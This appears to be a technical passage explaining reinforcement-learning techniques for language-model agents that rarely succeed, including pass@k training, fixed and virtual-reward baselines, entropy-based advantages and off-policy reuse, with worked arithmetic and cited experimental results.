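The new objective multiplies each task's ordinary gradient by *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹. For *k* = 8, this factor is about 7.5 at a success rate of 1% and 0.06 at 50%. An agent that passes half its attempts already has a 99.6% chance of at least one pass in eight, so a higher success rate would raise that chance very little.

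The ordinary gradient is *p* times the average direction of the passing attempts, so the last two columns of the table show how much weight each objective gives that direction.

| Success rate | Factor for *k* = 8 | Weight, ordinary training | Weight, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 6.25% | 5.1 | 0.063 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 0.4% (1 in 256) | 7.8 | 0.004 | 0.030 |

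Under pass@8, the easiest and hardest tasks in the table get almost the same weight, and tasks with a success rate near one in eight get the most. This shifts the weights more than GRPO does by dividing by the standard deviation.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to estimate this gradient from a group of *n* attempts, as long as *n* is at least *k*. In the version they used for their experiments, the program considers every way of choosing *k* attempts from the group. A passing attempt earns credit for each choice in which it is the only pass, because that set would have failed without it. If *c* attempts pass, each of them gets the weight

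$$w_{\text{pass}}=\binom{n-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and each failure gets 0. In a group of eight with *k* = 4, a lone pass gets a weight of 0.5. Two passes get 0.29 each, and four get only 0.06 each.

If no attempt passes, no set contains a pass, so every weight is 0. A larger *k* gives a rare pass more weight, but the agent still has to produce one.

### Where pass@k training helped

Walder and Karkhanis trained two small open models, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), using 16 attempts per problem. The tasks were competition mathematics, short programming problems, and the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a model infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The table compares results on problems held out from training, after ordinary training (*k* = 1) and after training with *k* = 8.

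| Model and task | One attempt, *k* = 1 | One attempt, *k* = 8 | Any of 16, *k* = 1 | Any of 16, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2, puzzles | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
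| Llama 3.1, puzzles | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

In mathematics and programming, the models solved more problems in 16 tries but became slightly less reliable in a single try, which is worse for a user who runs an agent once. Training with *k* = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and *k* = 1 afterwards kept much of the improvement at 16 tries without reducing single-try reliability.

The puzzle results are more relevant to rare success. Ordinary training stalled on the puzzles, and Gemma solved only 12% of its training puzzles even once over the whole run. With *k* = 8 it solved 84%, and its single-attempt score on new puzzles also rose. Walder and Karkhanis think the objective improved exploration because it scores a set of attempts by its best member, and so doesn't push every attempt towards the same approach. In their mathematics runs, a larger *k* did keep policy entropy higher. With an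 entropy bonus tuned separately for each model and task, Gemma solved only 25% of the training puzzles.

An earlier method that sets *k* equal to the group size *n* reached 22%. That leaves only one set to consider, so the gradient estimate is noisier. Setting *k* to about half the group size worked far better here.

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also uses pass@k as the reward. It forms sets by resampling the attempts already made, then replaces the resampling with exact formulas for the advantages. It concludes that the more varied answers also helped the model exploit what it had learned, much as on the ARC puzzles.

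Pass@k training depends heavily on a reliable way to check answers. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tried it without an answer key, treating the model's most common answer as correct. The pass@k objective recovered only part of the exploration lost in training, and actual pass@k fell over time.

Faulty software tests could cause similar trouble on long tasks. Suppose an agent truly passes once in 256 attempts and the tests wrongly accept 1% of its failures. About 72% of the recorded passes are then false. Most of these are the only recorded pass in their group, and pass@k gives such passes the greatest weight.

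### Why it failed on the hardest problems

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result on hard mathematics problems that their model had failed 128 times in a row before training. As they increased *k*, the model solved fewer of these problems within eight attempts, and its average reward fell.

They give two reasons. If hard problems have nothing in common, success on one doesn't help with another, so the model can improve only on problems it already sometimes passes. The pass@k formula they used also gives failures part of the credit, which narrows the gap between a rare pass and the failures around it.

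Their first reason follows from the gradient. At a success rate of 0.6%, the average on these problems before training, pass@8 multiplies the gradient by about 7.7. If every problem in a batch is that hard, all their gradients grow by nearly the same factor, so pass@8 doesn't shift weight from easy problems to hard ones. It then works much like a higher learning rate, and training has no more passing attempts to learn from than before.

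The second reason depends on how the training program applies the formula. Qu and colleagues started from a simpler estimator, also by Walder and Karkhanis, which gives each pass a weight of *k*/*n* and each failure

$$w_{\text{fail}}=\frac{k}{n}\left[1-\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}\right]$$

They used these weights as rewards for standard reinforcement learning, which in their setup subtracts the group's mean. In a group of eight attempts with one pass, the reward gap between the pass and each failure is 0.125 at *k* = 1 and 0.29 at *k* = 4. At *k* = 8 the gap is zero, because all eight attempts belong to the same set and share its success.

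Training used eight attempts per problem, and the paper gives *k* = 8 as an example of a high value. With *k* = 8, subtracting the group mean would remove the update from every group, including those with passes. The estimator behind the puzzle results would instead give a lone pass its largest possible weight. Walder and Karkhanis warn that subtracting an ordinary average from these weights biases the gradient, because each weight depends on every attempt in the group. Some of the decline at large *k* may therefore come from the implementation rather than the objective.

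Even with the better estimator, pass@k should help mainly when some groups already contain a pass and easier tasks or a narrowing policy would otherwise keep those passes from having much effect on training. The ARC puzzles apparently met both conditions, since the models solved some of them from the start and ordinary training then stalled. On very long tasks, there is often no group that contains a pass.

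### Adding randomness to the policy

If passes are too rare, a developer might try to make the agent's attempts more varied. One way is to add an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over more tokens. Raising the upper clipping limit also increases variety, though less directly, by allowing a larger increase in the probability of unlikely tokens that appear in a passing attempt.

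Qu and colleagues tried both an entropy bonus and a higher clipping limit on their hard problems. With the entropy bonus and a KL penalty, entropy rose sharply early in training and never came back down, but the share of problems with at least one pass in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training. The higher clipping limit also raised entropy, but the model did not solve meaningfully more problems.

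The proposed explanation for the clipping result is that one update on a rare passing attempt can't make the whole attempt likely, but it can take probability away from the model's usual choices. Some tokens gain far more probability than others. These are often words such as "wait" or "maybe" that signal a change of approach, and the model is least certain what to write after them. Over many updates, this makes the output more random without teaching the model the successful path.

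Jin and colleagues found that a higher clipping limit prevented entropy collapse, but the two results are compatible. More variety may help a model that has stopped trying approaches it could carry out, but a model with no workable approach will mostly fail in more varied ways.

Random variation also does more harm in a long attempt. In the earlier example, a hard task has three points where the agent must do something unusual, which it does 20% of the time at each. If the task also has 300 routine steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it passes about once in 169 attempts.

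An entropy bonus that raises the probability of each unusual choice to 30% but lowers reliability on each routine step to 99% cuts the success rate to about one in 755. The agent makes the right unusual choices more often but then fails because of a routine mistake. A bonus applied only at the three important points would help, but the developer would have to know where they are.

### Penalising every failure

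GRPO gets nothing from an all-fail group because it compares each reward with the group's mean. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, replace that mean with a fixed value of one half and double the result:

$$A=2r-1$$

A pass always gets +1 and a failure always gets −1. Eight failures therefore produce eight negative advantages, and the update makes everything the agent wrote in those attempts less likely.

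It isn't obvious that this should lead anywhere useful, but Nie and colleagues prove that it does on average. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average direction that makes failing attempts more likely is −∇*p*/(1 − *p*), because passes and failures share a total probability of 1. Multiplying by the advantage of −1 reverses it, so the average contribution from all-fail groups is

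$$(1-p)^n\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=(1-p)^{n-1}\,\nabla p$$

This points towards a higher success rate, and it is exactly the gradient of pass@n divided by *n*. The theorem requires *p* to be above zero and its gradient to be nonzero. If the agent has no chance of passing, the average contribution is zero too.

The direction comes from averaging over many different failures. In the earlier example, an agent makes one wrong edit 60% of the time, another wrong edit 39% of the time and the right edit 1% of the time. After a failure with the first edit, the update lowers that edit's raw score by 0.40, raises the other wrong edit's score by 0.39 and raises the right edit's by 0.01. A failure with the second edit has a similar effect, with the two wrong edits swapped. The update from any one group therefore mostly moves the agent from one mistake to another. Over many failures, the large changes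 nearly cancel, and the small increase for the right edit remains.

The noise gets worse as success gets rarer. For the same average update, a fixed baseline of one half produces about 1.3 times as much variance as the ideal baseline *p* when the agent passes 25% of the time. At a success rate of 1 in 256, it produces about 64 times as much and therefore needs about 64 times as many attempts to find the direction equally well. (This assumes that every attempt's direction is about equally large.)

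The fixed baseline also doesn't make the average update larger at that success rate. In groups of eight, GRPO's average update is about 2.6∇*p*, all of which comes from the 3% of groups that contain a pass. The fixed baseline's average update is 2∇*p*, and about half of it comes from all-fail groups.

### Why the fixed baseline did so well in mathematics

The experimental results look much better than we would expect from this arithmetic. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and tested it on 1,319 other problems.

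| Training | Attempts per group | Test problems solved | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.5% | – |
| Group mean | 4 | 28.4% | 7 |
| Fixed baseline | 4 | 73.8% | 7 |
| Group mean | 8 | 81.7% | 7 |
| Fixed baseline | 8 | 85.8% | 5 |

With groups of four, the fixed baseline did 45 points better than the group mean, and its worst run beat the best run with the group mean. In one logged run with the group mean, every attempt failed in 55% of groups and every attempt passed in 14.5%. But doubling the group size produced an even larger gain, though it required twice as many attempts, and it cut the fixed baseline's lead to four points.

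The researchers argue that an algorithm has to get some signal from zero-variance groups and that the average size of its updates matters less. Their evidence is a test of a milder version that gives each failure in an all-fail group of four an advantage of −0.25. They calculate that its average update at a 25% success rate is smaller than the group-mean method's. The model trained with it still solved 45.9% of the test problems, compared with 28.4% for the group-mean method.

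The low starting score suggests another explanation. Motwani and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single school word problems before any training, so a larger, newer model scoring 25.5% may have been failing for reasons other than the mathematics, such as leaving answers unfinished or formatting them incorrectly. If most failures share one habit, penalising every failure discourages that habit quickly, and the updates don't cancel each other out.

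The researchers' own test with sampled answers also suggests that the model already had most of the ability. The fixed baseline raised the share of correct answers by 11.9 percentage points, but raised the share of problems solved at least once in 100 tries by only 2.2 points.

Attempts at long agent tasks can share failures of this kind. In the data-warehouse experiment by Hu and colleagues, about half of the untrained model's attempts ran out of space before submitting anything. A fixed baseline might discourage whatever used up the space. It helps less if the agent submits on time and each attempt contains a different bug.

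Penalising failures also penalises the correct work in them. *EP-GRPO* used a language model to judge each step of the answers to 500 mathematics problems, without telling it whether the final answer was right. The model rated 51.5% of the steps in the wrong answers as correct.

Suppose an agent opens the right file in 90% of its attempts but then fails to fix the bug. In 43% of groups of eight, every attempt opens that file. Because all eight attempts fail, a fixed baseline makes opening the file less likely, even though it was the right choice. GRPO avoids this, even in groups with both passes and failures, because its updates to a choice that all eight attempts share at the same point cancel out. With a fixed baseline, the drop is offset only in groups where the agent sometimes opens a different file and is penalised for it.

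A smaller baseline would do less damage. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combine the average reward on one task with the average across tasks, and prove that this makes the updates less noisy. If the agent passes 25% of attempts across the batch and the formula gives that average a weight of one fifth, an all-fail group has a baseline of 0.05, and each failure gets −0.05 before any scaling. At a true success rate of 1 in 256, this baseline produces about 1.5 times the variance of the ideal one instead of 64 times. The method aims to estimate each task's success rate more accurately when groups are small, so a task with no passes produces only a small update.

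### Adding rewards for attempts that never happened

Another way to avoid dividing zero by zero is to add made-up rewards to the group. Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), the method of He and colleagues, does this when the share of zero-variance groups in a batch exceeds a threshold, which starts at 50% and adjusts during training. If that share is *z*, the program adds *K* virtual rewards to each zero-variance group of *n* attempts:

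$$K=\max\left(1,\min\left(n,\lceil n\sqrt{z}\,\rceil\right)\right),\qquad v_j=0.1\cdot\frac{K-j+1}{K}$$

The second formula gives the virtual rewards, numbered *j* = 1 to *K*, for a group in which every attempt failed. They affect only the mean and standard deviation. They have no accompanying text, so the model has nothing to imitate.

For example, if 60% of groups have zero variance, an all-fail group of eight gets seven virtual rewards, from 0.1 down to about 0.014. The mean of all 15 rewards is 0.027 and their standard deviation is 0.035, so each real failure gets an advantage of (0 − 0.027) / 0.035 = −0.77. The choice of 0.1 makes no practical difference, because scaling all the virtual rewards changes the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

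*MCPO* (2026) describes a simpler related method, NGRPO, which adds one virtual pass to an all-fail group. If the group had eight failures, GRPO's usual formula would then give each of them an advantage of −0.35.

Every failure in the group gets the same negative number, so the direction of the update again comes only from averaging over failures. The theorem of Nie et al. applies here too, with 0.77 in place of 1. He et al. acknowledge that the virtual rewards bias the gradient but prefer a biased update to none. For a single task, the average update still favors passing, so the bias mainly changes how much each task counts.

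They tested AVSPO on mathematics, using the same six models in which they had measured zero-variance groups. It scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than GRPO at every model size, without any additional attempts, and the share of groups with no variance fell by about 60%. This drop is weaker evidence than the higher scores, because made-up rewards create variance whether or not the model learns from it.

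The method also adds virtual rewards below 1 to groups in which every attempt passed, which gives each pass a positive advantage. Some of the gain may therefore come from reinforcing correct answers. Adding virtual rewards only to all-fail groups would separate this effect from that of learning from failed attempts. That test would be more useful for long tasks, where nearly all zero-variance groups are all-fail.

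### Using the model's own uncertainty

So far, every token in a failed attempt gets the same penalty. RL-ZVP, a method from 2025, varies it with the policy's entropy at each token. According to *MCPO*, it trains on both all-pass and all-fail groups. In outline, the advantage of token *t* in attempt *i* is

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\pm f(H_{i,t})$$

where *H* is the policy's entropy at that token, *f* is a function that sets the size of the advantage, and the sign depends on whether the group passed or failed.

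Entropy helps locate the important decisions. *EP-GRPO* tested this on 2,460 mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly, by randomly replacing 5% of the tokens in each answer. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones.

But entropy can't show which decision was wrong. An agent may be unsure which of two files contains the bug, choose correctly, and then fail because it confidently calls a function that doesn't exist. Entropy is high at the file choice, even though the mistake is the function call. The pass/fail result still determines only whether to make the agent's choices more or less likely.

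*EP-GRPO* compares the current policy with a reference model. When every attempt in a group fails, tokens that are more likely under the current policy than under the reference model get the strongest penalty, and tokens that are less likely get a mild reward. Both changes move the policy back towards the reference model, much as a KL penalty does. This may undo a bad habit the agent picked up during training, but it can't teach the agent anything the reference model doesn't already do. Like the KL penalty, it also has no effect at the first update.

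### Getting more from a rare pass

A developer who runs hundreds of long attempts to get one pass will want to reuse that pass in later updates. But each update changes the policy, so a saved attempt soon comes from an outdated version of the agent. The standard correction multiplies the attempt's contribution to the update by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

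On long attempts this ratio becomes unstable. If each of 30,000 tokens has become 0.01% more likely, the ratio for the whole attempt is about 20. Training programs usually limit such ratios, which reduces the noise but biases the update.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid the ratio to the old policy. Their method, GGPO, adjusts each reward for how far the policy has moved from a reference model and compares the adjusted rewards within a group:

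$$R_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid x)}$$

Here *a* is the whole response to task *x*, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. The program replaces the reference model with a fresh copy of the policy at regular intervals. When β is small, the total weight on passing attempts is largest if only one attempt in the group passed, as with pass@k. A passing attempt that has already become much more likely gets less weight than one that has not.

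In tests on mathematics, models trained with GGPO kept their accuracy when they trained on up to 128 batches from one set of attempts, while models trained with GRPO became less accurate. This could be useful when collecting a new set takes 12 hours. GGPO still discards groups in which every attempt failed, so the agent must already pass some of the time.

Evidence on replaying old attempts is mixed. When Nie and colleagues added a loss that replayed stored answers to their fixed-baseline training, the average score was 67.8%, compared with 73.8% without replay, a difference that could be due to chance. With the milder penalty, replay raised the score from 45.9% to 49.8%. Both results come from short answers to school problems. On a long software task, replaying the only passing attempt would also keep reinforcing its accidental features.
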